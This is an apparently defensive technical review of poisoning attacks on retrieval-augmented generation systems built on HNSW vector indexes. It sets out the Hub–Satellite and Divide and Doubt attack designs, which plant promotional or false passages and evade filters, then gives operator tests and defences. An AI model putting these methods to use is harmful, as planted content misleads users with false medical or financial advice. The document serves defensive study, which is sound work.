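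On new questions, both attacks succeeded much less often in larger collections. PoisonedRAG's retrieval success rate fell from 90.8% with 10,000 documents to 9.6% with 100,000. Topic-FlipRAG's rate, using 40 poisoned documents, fell from 93.7% with 10,000 documents to 9.2% with 500,000.

Most of this decline probably comes from the collection's growth rather than the graph. A larger collection contains more genuine documents that match each question, and these would push poisoned ones out of an exact search too. To isolate the effect of HNSW, the researchers ran Topic-FlipRAG under HNSW and under exact search. On the questions used to build the poisoned documents, its success rate was 8.6 percentage points lower under HNSW with 500,000 documents and 17.4 points lower with one million. They report the same trend for new questions.

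The paper doesn't give the index's recall, so it is unclear whether HNSW missed poisoned documents more often than genuine ones. Other attacks lost much less effectiveness when HNSW replaced exact search. Pathak and Sharma's groups of ten records did almost as well, and so did the Black-Hole Attack with two of its three embedding models. Those indexes held only 100,000 records, and both attacks place several records in almost the same spot, so a search that finds one may be more likely to find the rest.

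### Documents that lead to one another

HNSW links records whose vectors are close together, so an attacker can influence the links by choosing what the poisoned documents are about. In the Hub–Satellite attack, each Satellite document addresses one kind of question within a topic, such as medication or foot care for diabetes. A few Hub documents cover the subject matter these questions share and are meant to link other documents. A capitalized Hub need not be a hub in the earlier sense.

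Suppose someone asks how to prevent foot ulcers, and the search examines a Hub before it finds the foot-care Satellite. If the Satellite is on the Hub's neighbour list, it becomes a candidate for the results, and its own neighbour list may lead to more poisoned documents.

All the poisoned documents on a topic make the same claim about the same product or practice. One set promotes payday loans as a way to manage debt, and another promotes azithromycin, an antibiotic, for colds and flu. The attacker knows the target uses HNSW, but doesn't know the graph's settings or links, or what users will ask.

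### The test on two million documents

The main test covered eight topics and used Wikipedia collections of up to two million documents. For each topic, Chen and colleagues added either 40 poisoned documents (2 Hubs and 38 Satellites) or 60 (4 Hubs and 56 Satellites). Forty documents are 0.002% of the largest collection. The index used M = 16, efConstruction = 200 and efSearch = 128, and a language model received the top five documents. The researchers built three graphs for each setting and averaged the results.

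A language model wrote the 5,000 test questions for each topic. Every question asked for advice or a recommendation, and the model was instructed not to name the promoted product. The table shows the results with Llama 3.1-8B as the answering model.

| Wikipedia documents | Poisoned documents | Retrieval success rate | Answers that promoted the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 40 | 88.7% | 41.3% |
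| 1 million | 40 | 78.1% | 32.8% |
| 2 million | 40 | 72.5% | 29.5% |
| 500,000 | 60 | 89.6% | 42.7% |
| 1 million | 60 | 79.4% | 34.4% |
| 2 million | 60 | 74.0% | 31.3% |

Increasing the number of poisoned documents from 40 to 60 made little difference. With a larger answering model, Qwen3-30B, the share of promotional answers in the largest collection rose from 25.9% to 27.6%.

A program judged the answers by keywords. It counted an answer as a success if the answer repeated the claim or named the product along with positive wording and a relevant benefit, but it rejected answers that contained a warning. On a sample of 4,000 answers, the program counted 35.8% as successes, slightly more than the 33.6% that GPT-4o counted. Some successes may also be mild. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the best first medication for type 2 diabetes. The model recommends metformin, a standard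 drug, but adds that "juicing" could complement it and delay the need for other drugs.

Without any retrieved documents, the two models mentioned the promoted products in less than 0.7% of their answers. Answers based on clean documents would have been a better baseline, because a genuine article about payday loans may also describe their advantages.

The attack was less successful with questions from real users, which Chen and colleagues collected from public datasets, about 77 per topic. With 40 poisoned documents among two million, the retrieval success rate was 59.2% and the share of promotional answers was 24.1%. The embedding model also affected the results. The main test appears to have used the same model to prepare the documents as to index them, which favours the attacker. When the target used a different model, the retrieval success rate was 59.6% with one and 66.3% with another.

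The rate also varied between specialised collections of two million documents. It was 48.0% for medical abstracts from PubMed, 49.3% for company filings with the US financial regulator, and 93.1% for texts from an environmental health database. That database probably contains few documents that give advice on mould or household pests, so the poisoned ones had little competition. The number of genuine documents that answer a question therefore seems to matter at least as much as the total number in the index.

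### How much the links add

Chen and colleagues measured what the Hubs contribute by comparing the full attack with an equally large set of Satellites alone. With 40 poisoned documents and efSearch = 16, the retrieval success rate was 56.30% for the Satellites alone and 65.90% for the full attack. Some of this 9.60-point gain could come from documents that match the questions better. Exact search isolates that part because it ignores the graph's links, and under exact search the gain was only 0.69 points. The remaining 8.91 points come from the graph search.

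| Poisoned documents | Gain under HNSW, efSearch = 16 | Gain under exact search | Gain from the graph, efSearch = 16 | Gain from the graph, efSearch = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9.60 points | 0.69 points | 8.91 points | 0.71 points |
| 60 | 8.90 points | 0.35 points | 8.56 points | 0.96 points |

(The 8.56 differs from 8.90 − 0.35 because of rounding.)

Ordinary similarity therefore explains most of the attack's success. At efSearch = 16, the graph contributed 8.91 of 65.90 points, or about 14%. At efSearch = 256, with 60 poisoned documents, it contributed 0.96 of 74.1 points, or about 1%. The graph's effect matters most in systems with a low efSearch, such as those that keep a default of 10 or 40.

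Raising efSearch removes the Hubs' advantage but doesn't stop the attack. With 60 poisoned documents, the retrieval success rate rose from 68.5% at efSearch = 16 to 73.8% at 128 and 74.1% at 256. A wider search finds the Satellites without help from the Hubs, so raising efSearch for better recall also makes the search retrieve poisoned documents slightly more often.

The comparison can't show whether the Hubs produced the gain. When the researchers removed the Hubs, they also generated new Satellites without requiring them to resemble the Hubs. The original Satellites may have been easier to reach because they lay closer together. Averaging over three graphs evens out chance differences between graphs, but not between batches of generated text. The paper gives no margin of error for the 8.91-point difference.

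Changing how the documents were written had a larger effect than the Hubs did. The standard documents must present the promoted product as the cause of the benefits they describe. Dropping this requirement raised the retrieval success rate for 40 documents among two million from 72.5% to 88.2%, but lowered the share of promotional answers from 29.5% to 20.6%. The attacker has to trade ease of retrieval against influence on the answer.

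Insertion order hardly affected the retrieval success rate. The researchers inserted the poisoned documents first, inserted them last, or added them to a finished index, and the rate differed by at most 0.15 points among the three cases. An operator therefore gains no protection by adding trusted documents first.

### Would genuine documents form the same group?

In the index of two million documents, links between the 40 poisoned documents joined them all into one connected group. About 45% of the Satellites had a direct link with a Hub. After a search reached its first poisoned document, it visited an average of 25.9 of the other 39 at efSearch = 16 and 37.4 at efSearch = 128.

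Chance can't explain this. *RACORN* (Kim and Choe, 2026) measured an average of about 10 to 22 outgoing links per record on the base layer of HNSW graphs with M = 16. If 40 documents chosen at random from two million had 20 links each, the expected number of links among them would be 40 × 20 × 39/2,000,000, or about 0.016. The paper also tested searches that could move only between records that matched a filter and were at most two links apart. When a random 0.1% of the records matched, every search ran out of candidates before finding the 100 results requested.

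But the poisoned documents aren't a random selection, since they all discuss one topic and one product. Chen and colleagues report no measurement for the obvious control, 40 genuine documents on the same topic. Evidence from other work is indirect. *ACORN* (2024), a paper on filtered search, found that records matching a filter formed connected groups in real datasets, though its graphs keep more links than ordinary HNSW. Munyampirwa and colleagues found that the most visited records in ordinary data are strongly connected to one another.

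In most of the collections tested for *Dynamic Graph Indexing for Label-Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026), records with similar labels were not systematically closer together. The exception was a set of Yelp reviews labelled by type of business, with a correlation of 0.48 between label similarity and distance. Documents grouped by topic and embedded from their text most resemble the Yelp case, so 40 genuine articles on diabetes would probably be at least partly connected too. A connected group is therefore not a sign of poisoning unless operators have compared it with genuine documents on the same topic.

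The search-path measurements need the same caution, because a search that first found a Satellite through a Hub might well have found it by another route a few steps later. The share of questions for which a search first found some Satellite through a Hub rose from 29.2% to 78.2% as efSearch increased, so it was highest at the settings where the Hubs added least to retrieval.

### Five defences

Chen and colleagues tested five existing defences. The table gives the results for attacks with 40 poisoned documents.

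| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting hubs | Found none of the poisoned documents and flagged up to about 1% of genuine ones |
| Filtering by perplexity | Removing half of the poisoned documents also removed 25.6% of genuine ones, about 512,000 |
| Clustering the top five | With one poisoned document present, removed it in 21.3% of cases, and removed 63.3% of genuine ones |
| Rewriting the question | Left the average share of promotional answers at 34.5% |
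| Reranking the top 50 | Lowered the share of promotional answers among two million documents from 29.5% to 26.7% |

The hub detector counted how often each record appeared among the 20 nearest neighbours in a sample of searches, and how many links led to it. Both counts cover the whole collection, but the attack spreads its influence over 40 documents within one topic. The scan by Habler and colleagues had the same weakness until they limited its queries to the targeted subject. The Hub–Satellite paper does not report a scan limited to one topic.

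Its figures suggest that such a scan is worth trying. With 500,000 documents, poisoned ones filled all five places for 35.4% of the questions and at least one place for 88.7%. They therefore took an average of at least 5 × 0.354 + (0.887 − 0.354), or about 2.3, of the five places. On average, each of the 40 poisoned documents appeared for at least 5.8% of the topic's questions. If 1,000 genuine documents shared the remaining 2.7 places, each would appear for 0.27% on average. Some popular genuine documents would appear much more often, so the scan would still need a reviewer.

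Pathak and Sharma's detector, which monitors queries after documents are admitted, would probably do worse, because Hub–Satellite documents appear for many different questions on a topic, as useful new articles would.

The other defences failed for different reasons. A perplexity filter that removed half of the poisoned documents would leave 20, and when the researchers deleted 20 at random, the other 20 still had a retrieval success rate of 60.8% among two million documents. The clustering method, RAGDefender, removed 79.3% of genuine documents from the top five even when none was poisoned. Rewriting the question works best against texts fitted to one exact wording, but the poisoned documents cover many wordings. Reranking had little effect, probably because the poisoned documents discuss what the user asked about.

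Splitting the documents into 512-token chunks with a 128-token overlap slightly raised the retrieval success rate. This was a mild test because satellites are roughly 580 to 650 tokens long, so most would yield two large chunks, each probably still containing much of the argument. In tests by Nie and colleagues, far smaller chunks of 128 characters weakened older attacks.

None of these defences checked where a document came from or compared its claims with those of other new documents. Forty recent texts that credit the same product with the same benefit stand out as a group, even if each looks ordinary alone. An attacker could publish them gradually on different sites, but would still have to repeat the claim to influence many answers.

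### Comparison with other attacks

Hub–Satellite had a retrieval success rate of 72.5%, compared with 1.8% for Topic-FlipRAG and 0.4% for PoisonedRAG, with 40 poisoned documents among two million and Llama as the answering model. The gap is partly due to the choice of attacks for comparison. PoisonedRAG is designed for questions known in advance, but Chen and colleagues used it to generate four documents for each of ten questions and then tested it on 5,000 others.

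Topic-FlipRAG was at a disadvantage for different reasons. It was designed to shift opinions on questions known in advance, but here it had to promote a product on new questions. It could also change at most 30% of the tokens in existing documents, while the Hub–Satellite texts were written from scratch.

Some of the baseline figures are also inconsistent. The index retrieves documents before the language model answers, so the retrieval success rate shouldn't depend on the model. With 40 documents among 500,000, Hub–Satellite's rates for the two models are 88.71% and 88.73%, but Topic-FlipRAG's are 9.2% and 17.0%, and the paper doesn't explain why. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall ranking, but it makes the exact size of Hub–Satellite's advantage uncertain.

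Chen and colleagues describe two closer competitors but did not test them. GASLITE optimises texts for unseen questions about a concept but needs the embedding model's weights, and UniC-RAG covers a large set of known questions by grouping them. The most informative baseline is probably their own Satellite-only set. Its rate of 56.3% at efSearch = 16 suggests that an attacker can get most of the benefit by writing varied documents on a topic, without designing them for the graph.

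A few other attacks involve graphs, but not the search graph. DiscourseFlip (2026) arranges a topic's questions in a network to decide how to distribute its poisoned documents. Attacks on GraphRAG target a knowledge graph, whose links represent relations between facts in the texts.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the Hub–Satellite experiment, published a reply to it, or designed a second document attack for HNSW's search graph. The estimate of 8.91 points therefore comes only from one team's generated documents, tested with one embedding model on Wikipedia.

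## Test an HNSW index against adversarial neighbours

The Hub–Satellite results come from one team's documents and indexes, so operators have to test their own HNSW index to know how it would behave. A new record can compete with other records for a place in the results, and it can change the neighbour lists that later searches follow. Exact search shows only the first effect. To see the second, operators have to run exact search and HNSW on the same records and compare the results.

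Average recall is a poor way to detect a hidden document. Suppose k is 10 and an attacker hides a safety notice that five of 3,000 test queries should return. Each of those five queries loses one of its ten correct results, so average recall falls by 5 × 0.1/3,000, or about 0.00017. An index that scored 0.98 before the attack would still score 0.98, even though none of the five queries would return the notice.

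### Four outcomes for each record

For a poisoned record, the two searches can agree or disagree.

| Poisoned record | HNSW returns it | HNSW misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search returns it | It really is among the nearest. Removing it helps, but changing the graph doesn't | The graph happens to hide it. It may appear after a rebuild or at a higher efSearch |
| Exact search doesn't return it | HNSW missed a closer record, and this one took its place | It doesn't affect this query's results |

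A record outside the true top k can appear only if the search missed one that belongs there.

The same comparison works for a legitimate record that a query should find.

| Legitimate record | HNSW returns it | HNSW misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search returns it | The search works for this query | The graph search has failed |
| Exact search doesn't return it | HNSW missed closer records, so this one moved up by luck | Closer records pushed it out, or it never ranked high enough |

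To separate the two explanations in the last cell, the operator needs the exact results from before the new records arrived.

### Freeze a copy and measure it

The test needs an isolated copy of the index, with its own login and no replication to live machines. The operator should copy the live graph files instead of rebuilding the graph, because rebuilding would repair links that earlier updates broke.

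The operator then saves everything that could change a result: the vectors, the distance measure, the normalisation, M, efConstruction, efSearch, k, any filters, the software version and the test query vectors. If the index searches compressed vectors, exact search should use the same compressed vectors. Otherwise, compression errors will look like graph failures.

Fixing the random seed doesn't always reproduce an HNSW graph. Martinico, Nardini and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* that standard HNSW software inserts records from several processor threads at once, so the links depend on the threads' timing. Their library, kANNolo, finds neighbours for a whole batch of records before it writes any links, then sorts the new links into a fixed order, so two builds with the same data, settings and seed produce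 identical files on the same type of machine. Operators of other software can build with a single thread, or build several graphs and measure how much the results vary.

Before adding anything, the operator runs every test query with both searches. These clean results are the baseline for the rest of the test.

### Choose the queries and the protected records

The test needs ordinary queries from the search log and queries that an attacker might want to influence. It also needs a list of protected records, such as safety notices, with several differently worded queries for each. Exact search on the clean copy should return each protected record for all of its queries. If it doesn't, the wording or the embedding model is the cause, and the query can't test the graph.

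Stored vectors are a poor substitute for real queries when tuning an index for recall. Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned three types of index, including HNSW, to an average recall of 0.99 using stored vectors as queries. They then ran real queries, which were user questions or text searches for images. At k = 100, between 51.4% and 99.6% of these queries had a recall below 0.99, and between 8.1% and 95.8% had a recall below 0.9. When they tuned the indexes with 1,000 real queries instead, 4.5% to 18.7% of queries had a recall below 0.99 in the cases where the index could reach the target average.

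### Add test records

Four kinds of test record cover the attacks and failures described so far.

| Test records | How to make them | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | Copy a protected record 40 times with small changes | Other records link to a copy instead of the original, which disappears when someone deletes the copies |
| Crowded neighbourhood | Place more than efSearch records in a tight group near a query, but farther from it than the protected record | The search fills its list with the group and stops early |
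| Cluster centres | Average the vectors in each cluster and scale the result to length 1 | A record appears for many unrelated queries |
| Linked group | Write about 40 documents on one topic, a few of them general and the rest on separate questions | A search that finds one document goes on to find the others |

Near-duplicates are worth testing because HNSW's selection rule often links a record outside a group of near-duplicates to only one member of the group. If that member is a copy, searches may depend on it to find the original.

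If attackers can add only text, the operator should write test texts and embed them with the live model. These texts can contain a harmless marker in place of a false claim. A second test, with vectors written directly to the copy of the index, shows the worst case. The operator should keep its results separate from the text results.

Each set of test records needs a control made up of an equal number of genuine documents on the same subject. Adding any 40 documents will displace some results and change some links, so only damage beyond what the control causes is evidence of a special weakness.

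### Search again under different settings

The operator adds the test records to the copied graph as the live system would, then runs both searches over the new collection. Exact search has to run again because the true nearest records may have changed.

Next, the operator repeats the HNSW searches with efSearch at, for example, half, twice, four times and sixteen times the live value. If a protected record reappears at a higher setting, the original search was too narrow. If it stays missing even at a very high setting, there may be no chain of links to it. Settings below k may have no effect, because some implementations, such as kANNolo, always use the larger of efSearch and k.

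Each change to the link count M, the insertion order or the random seed requires a new graph, and it is best to change one at a time. In the Hub–Satellite experiment, Chen and colleagues found that M affected the retrieval success rate less than efSearch did. With 40 poisoned documents among two million, the rate was 72.5% when the search returned five documents and 64.2% when it returned three, so rates are comparable only when the number of documents returned, k, is the same.

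Finally, the operator deletes the test records and measures everything again. If the software first marks records as deleted and reclaims their space later, the operator should measure after each step.

### The measures

In the table below, n is the number of queries and N the number of stored records. H(q) is the set of k records that HNSW returns for query q, E(q) is the set that exact search returns, and P is the set of poisoned or test records. The sign # means "the number of".

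| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Recall of one query | R(q) = #(H(q) ∩ E(q)) / k |
| First percentile of recall | The recall in position 0.01 × n after sorting from lowest to highest |
| Share of queries below a floor δ | #{q : R(q) < δ} / n |
| Share of records that find themselves | #{x : x ∈ H(x)} / N |
| Retrieval success rate | #{q : H(q) contains a record from P} / n |
| Poisoned share of the top k | Σ #(H(q) ∩ P) / (n × k) |
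| Graph-specific effect | (h₁ − h₀) − (e₁ − e₀) |
| Distance computations per query | Σ c(q) / n, where c(q) is the count for query q |

The graph-specific effect is (h₁ − h₀) − (e₁ − e₀), where h₀ and h₁ are the HNSW results before and after a change, and e₀ and e₁ are the exact search results. Subtracting the change in the exact results removes the effect of ordinary competition. This calculation works for any measure that both searches can produce.

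A program searches for each stored vector and counts how many searches return that vector's own record, matched by identifier. At 0.7 milliseconds per search, the speed Chen and colleagues measured with 500,000 documents, checking an index of that size would take about six minutes. Exact duplicates need separate treatment, because a record with more than k identical copies can be missing from its own results even when the graph has no fault. A record that passes this test may still be missing from a real query's results, because a search for the record's own vector moves directly towards it.

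A rise in distance computations can show that searches are taking a longer route through the graph, but not whether they reach the right records. A fall also needs an explanation, because a search that stops early computes fewer distances than it should.

### What averages hide

Indexes with the same average recall can differ widely in how often they miss every correct result. In *Towards Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose Robustness-δ@K, the share of queries whose recall is at least δ. This is one minus the share below the floor in the table above. The researchers set several indexes to an average recall of 0.9 at k = 10 on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages. DiskANN, a graph index, returned all ten nearest records for 76.6% of queries but none of them for 4.8%. ScaNN, which divides vectors into cells, returned none for only about 0.9%.

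Across four datasets, graph indexes returned no correct results 3.4 to 7.6 times as often as cell-based ones at the same average recall. When Wang and colleagues examined some of HNSW's failures, they found that the search had entered the wrong region and stopped there. HNSW failed less often than DiskANN on MS MARCO, so the failure rate depends on the index as well as the data. Some of the MS MARCO figures are inconsistent, however. They report that 95.2% of DiskANN's queries reached a recall of 0.1 but 97.4% reached 0.2, which is impossible for the same set of results.

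Wang and colleagues prefer a floor to a percentile because recall at k = 10 can take only 11 values. On hard datasets, the recall that 99% of queries reached was zero for more than 60% of the configurations they tested, so it couldn't distinguish those configurations. A percentile can also favour the wrong index. With DiskANN, 95% of queries reached a recall of 0.7, against 0.6 with ScaNN, but a question-answering system was correct slightly more often with ScaNN (75.8% against 74.0%).

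*DARTH* (2025), a paper on stopping searches early, similarly measures the share of queries that miss a recall target and the average error in the worst 1%. All these measures treat the nearest records as interchangeable. A query with a recall of 0.9 has still failed if the missing record is the safety notice, so the test needs to count protected records individually.

Loh and Lee found that many searches can be incomplete even when average recall is very high. With queries similar to the stored data and an average recall of 0.99, between 5.0% and 19.2% of queries had recall below 0.99 at k = 100. In hnswlib, the share below 0.99 rose from 11.1% to 16.7% after five rounds of inserting and deleting 10% of a collection. No attacker was involved, so an operator who tests an index after months of updates should expect some failures in the baseline.

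HNSW can be tuned for the worst queries instead of the average, but it can't always reach the target. Loh and Lee looked for settings at which at most 1% of tuning queries fell below a recall of 0.99, and found them in 10 of 18 cases.

Their alternative, PQR-Search, limits the chance of low recall for every query. It rotates all vectors randomly, stores a short code for each, and uses the codes to rule out records that are probably too far away. The probability comes from the random rotation, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the queries being typical. In tests on fixed collections, 45 of 4,176,000 searches missed their recall target. A single query took 2.5 times as long as with HNSW tuned to an average recall of 0.99. The guarantee fails if an attacker learns the rotation. It also covers only recall, so it doesn't keep out poisoned records.

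### Insertion order can look like an attack

The order in which records enter an index can change how embedding models rank against each other, as well as the index's recall. Elliott and Clark ranked 16 models by retrieval quality, using hnswlib at efSearch = 10. The top model stayed first in every insertion order, but bge-micro was 12th when they inserted records randomly and 15th when they inserted them in ascending order of local dimension (the number of independent directions in which nearby data vary). An operator who compares two models using one graph for each may therefore mistake a difference between the graphs for a difference between the models.

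Martinico and colleagues give a likely reason why insertion order matters. HNSW is designed for records that arrive in random order, but hnswlib inserts them in whatever order the operator supplies, and text collections often keep passages from one document together. In one collection of text embeddings, consecutive vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.478, compared with 0.184 for random pairs. Shuffling the records before insertion raised recall by 3.71 points at efSearch = 25 and by 0.83 points at efSearch = 520. Without shuffling, hnswlib needed about 1.4 times as many distance computations to reach the same recall. On SIFT1M, where consecutive vectors are no more alike than random pairs, shuffling added only 0.12 points. Operators should therefore test the live insertion order as well as several random ones.

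Chen and colleagues found that inserting their poisoned documents first or last made almost no difference, but they moved at most 60 records in a large collection. The larger shifts came from reordering whole collections. If an attack appears to lower recall by two points but the graph was also rebuilt in a different order, the order alone could explain the loss.

### From counts to a verdict

This example uses invented figures and shows more damage than most operators should expect. An index holds 200,000 manuals and uses M = 16, efSearch = 40 and k = 5. The operator has 3,000 ordinary queries and 400 protected queries, one for each of 400 protected records. Before the test, the operator decides that the index fails if HNSW stops returning more than four protected records that exact search still returns.

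| Count | Clean copy | 40 genuine documents added | 40 test records added | Test records deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries: true neighbours returned, of 15,000 | 14,790 | 14,787 | 14,772 | 14,776 |
| Ordinary queries with a recall of 0, of 3,000 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Protected records found by exact search, of 400 | 400 | 399 | 388 | 400 |
| Protected records found by HNSW, of 400 | 398 | 397 | 361 | 379 |
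| Protected queries with an added record in exact results | 0 | 9 | 46 | 0 |
| Protected queries with an added record in HNSW results | 0 | 9 | 50 | 0 |

When the operator adds the test records, average recall on ordinary queries falls from 98.60% to 98.48% and only one more query has a recall of zero, neither of which would cause alarm.

The protected records show much more damage. Exact search loses 12 of them (3.00 percentage points) because test records rank higher. HNSW loses 37 (9.25 points). The graph-specific effect is −9.25 − (−3.00) = −6.25 points, or 25 records. With the genuine documents, both searches lose one record, so the graph-specific effect is zero.

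A net figure can hide changes in opposite directions, so the operator also classifies each of the 400 queries by which search finds its protected record. Both searches find it for 360 queries, neither for 11, HNSW alone for one, and exact search alone for 28. On the clean copy, exact search alone found it for two queries. HNSW still misses those two, so it has newly missed the record for 26 queries, above the limit of four.

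The graph raises the test records' retrieval success rate only slightly, from 46/400 (11.5%) under exact search to 50/400 (12.5%) under HNSW. The test records fill 92 of the 2,000 places in the HNSW results, a poisoned share of 4.6%. The main danger in this index is therefore that new records hide existing ones, not that the graph promotes the new ones.

Deleting the test records restores all 400 protected records under exact search, but HNSW still misses 21, compared with two at the start. Raising efSearch from 40 to 640 recovers only three. When the operator searches for each of the other 18 using its own vector, 16 are still missing from the results, so the likely cause is missing links. Rebuilding the graph from the original records brings the number found back to 398. The index fails the test, and after a real poisoning the operator would have to repair or rebuild the graph as well as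 delete the poisoned records.

### How many queries and graphs

If p is the true failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent queries is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. An operator who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. One failure raises this limit to about 0.16%, and five raise it to about 0.35%.

The limit applies only to queries like those in the sample, not to queries that an attacker designs. Even if only one query in a thousand fails, an attacker has many failures to look for. The queries must also be independent. If the sample contains 30 wordings of each of 100 questions, and all the wordings of a question succeed or fail together, the operator has effectively tested only 100 cases. With no failures in 100 cases, the limit is about 3%.

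Tests before and after a change should use the same queries. If an index fails on 1% of queries, a random sample of 1,000 will usually contain about 4 to 17 failures, so the measured failure rate could double between two different samples even when nothing has changed.

More queries can't make up for too few graphs, because all the queries on one graph share its links. Three graphs are enough for a rough idea of how much average results vary, but not to show that a particular record will be present after every rebuild. A record present in all three could be missing from as many as 63% of possible rebuilds at the same 95% confidence. Ten successful builds lower that limit to 26%, and 59 lower it to just under 5%. For a large index, checking every protected record after each rebuild takes less work than predicting which rebuilds will lose one.

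### Ways a test can mislead

Some mistakes make a damaged index look healthy, and others make a healthy one look damaged.

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Reusing exact results from before the insertion | A record that closer ones have displaced looks like a failure of the graph |
| Testing on a small fraction of the collection | Test records face less competition, and HNSW examines a larger share of the index |
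| Looking only at results after reranking | A reranker can push a test record out of sight or drop a protected record that HNSW found |
| Counting similar distances as matches | A near-duplicate counts as the protected record it has replaced |
| Changing the pass limit or efSearch after seeing the results | The index passes on the chosen queries but may fail on others |
| Trying only one kind of test record | The index may resist cluster centres but lose records after someone deletes near-duplicates |

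Loh and Lee note that recomputing exact distances to rerank the records HNSW found can remove wrong results, but can't add a record the search never examined.

In a poisoning test, the operator has to compare identifiers, because a record at nearly the same distance as a true neighbour may be a copy of a safety notice with one false sentence. *ANN Search* (2026) describes Tolerant Recall, which counts a result as correct if its distance to the query is close enough to that of a true neighbour. Loh and Lee also accept a different record at exactly the same distance. These measures are easy to misapply to poisoning tests because they are reasonable for ordinary search quality, where two almost identical product photographs may serve a user equally well.

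Test results can also go out of date, so operators should repeat the checks on protected records after large deletions, rebuilds, software upgrades and changes to the embedding model. These checks need only a few hundred searches, and operators can run the full test with added records less often.

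## Filter retrieved results, then trace and remove poison

Once a poisoned record is in the index, an operator can still filter it out of the search results before they reach the language model. But filtering protects one answer at a time and leaves the record in the index, so the operator also has to find it and anything else the attacker added, then remove it all without damaging the search graph.

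### Rerank passages with fragile scores

When an attacker replaces tokens one at a time to bring a text closer to a question, the resulting similarity score may depend on only a few of those tokens. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) tests passages for this weakness and reranks them accordingly.

For each passage, a program repeatedly masks random tokens and switches off random parts of the embedding model (20 times in the main test). Each time, it computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the similarity score would respond to small changes in a few of the model's parameters. It then divides the length of the average gradient by the root mean square of the individual gradients' lengths. The result is 1 if all the gradients are the same and lower if they differ.

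Suppose an ordinary passage gives the gradient (1, 0) every time, so its result is 1. A poisoned passage gives (1, 4) half the time, when its key tokens are visible, and (1, 0) the other half, when the program masks them. The average gradient is (1, 2), which has a length of 2.24, and the root mean square length is 3. The result is 2.24 / 3, or about 0.75, and the penalty is −ln(0.75), or about 0.29. A second penalty depends on the gradients farthest from the average.

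The program multiplies both penalties by a weight that should concentrate them on high-ranking passages. In practice the weight varies little, because cosine similarities lie close together. A passage 0.3 above the reference similarity gets a weight of 0.57, and one 0.3 below it gets 0.43.

Yin and colleagues tested three attacks by adding poisoned passages to a pool of 50 clean ones for each question. As judged by a language model, the attacks succeeded on average for 91% of questions on HotpotQA, 76% on Natural Questions and 89% on MS MARCO. ProGRank reduced all three figures to 0%. Attacks designed to evade it succeeded for 2% to 3% of questions.

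The effect on clean-data accuracy depended on the dataset. On HotpotQA, the F1 score fell from 0.440 to 0.304, while exact matches on Natural Questions rose from 17.5% to 22.5%, with wide variation between runs. ProGRank also took 4.7 seconds per query. GRADA, a graph-based reranker, took 0.9 seconds and let 3% to 8% of attacks succeed. It also gave more correct answers than ProGRank on Natural Questions under attack (57% against 38%), so it might be the better choice for a busy service.

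All three attacks optimised part of their text token by token, which can produce the unstable scores that ProGRank tests for. A false passage written well without this optimisation may have a stable score. The pools were also tiny compared with a real index, and Yin and colleagues leave tests with ANN search to future work.

### Group passages or isolate them

TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG group the retrieved passages by similarity before the language model answers. An attacker who generates five passages for the same question and answer often gets five similar vectors, so a tight group is suspicious. Both systems then also check the claims in the passages. Grouping can also remove legitimate passages that agree with each other. RAGDefender, a similar filter, did this in the Hub–Satellite tests.

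RobustRAG instead has the language model answer from each retrieved passage separately, and a program then combines the keywords in those answers. A poisoned passage can directly influence only the answer generated from it, which makes it possible to prove a limit on the damage.

A simple vote illustrates the proof. Suppose ten clean passages produce seven votes for the correct answer, one for a wrong answer and two for neither. An attacker who replaces two of the passages that voted correctly can change the count to five against three, so the correct answer still wins. Replacing three can produce a tie at four. In general, if the correct answer has c votes and the closest wrong one has w, the correct answer still wins if the attacker replaces fewer than (c − w)/2 passages.

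This is a certified defence, because the guarantee holds whatever the poisoned passages contain. ReliabilityRAG offers a related guarantee by mapping which passages contradict one another and selecting a consistent set, with more weight on reliable passages. Both guarantees assume a limit on how many retrieved passages are poisoned, but the index does not enforce that limit. For example, Hub–Satellite documents often filled all five places in the results, leaving no majority of clean passages.

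### Divide and Doubt

*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack on defences that compare passages. For each question, the attacker writes four passages that support the same false answer in different styles and for different reasons. The attack uses a program to reject sets whose wording overlaps too much, and a language model to check that each passage supports the answer on its own.

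The fifth passage casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. It might describe older sources as incomplete, then cite a later check that favours the false answer. It doesn't include the correct answer or any instruction about which source to trust.

The table shows the share of questions where the response contained the false answer but not the correct one. Each figure is an average over three language models, with 100 questions per dataset. The attacker had no access to the embedding model.

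| Defence | PoisonedRAG, HotpotQA | Divide and Doubt, HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | Divide and Doubt, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.7% | 89.7% | 87.7% |
| TrustRAG | 2.3% | 29.0% | 4.0% | 18.3% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2.3% | 26.3% | 3.7% | 18.7% |
| RAGuard (perplexity and unusually high similarity) | 5.7% | 63.7% | 58.3% | 81.0% |
| RobustRAG | 68.3% | 69.7% | 49.7% | 44.7% |
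| ReliabilityRAG | 92.7% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| RAGDefender | 92.0% | 91.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% |

Divide and Doubt did much better than PoisonedRAG against the two grouping defences, though these defences still stopped most of the attacks. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG did badly against both attacks because the attacker inserted five passages per question and the system retrieved five. The test exceeded the number of poisoned passages their certificates allow for, so the results don't refute the certificates, but they do show that a certificate is of little use to an operator who can't limit that number.

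The attack needed varied wording. In a separate test with one language model, 90.5% of the retrieved poisoned passages survived the grouping filter in TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, and the attack succeeded for 43.6% of questions. Without the limits on overlap, these figures fell to 42.9% and 26.5%. The gap between survival and success suggests that later checks stopped many attacks that grouping had missed. Using the doubting passage instead of another supporting passage added 6 to 7 percentage points.

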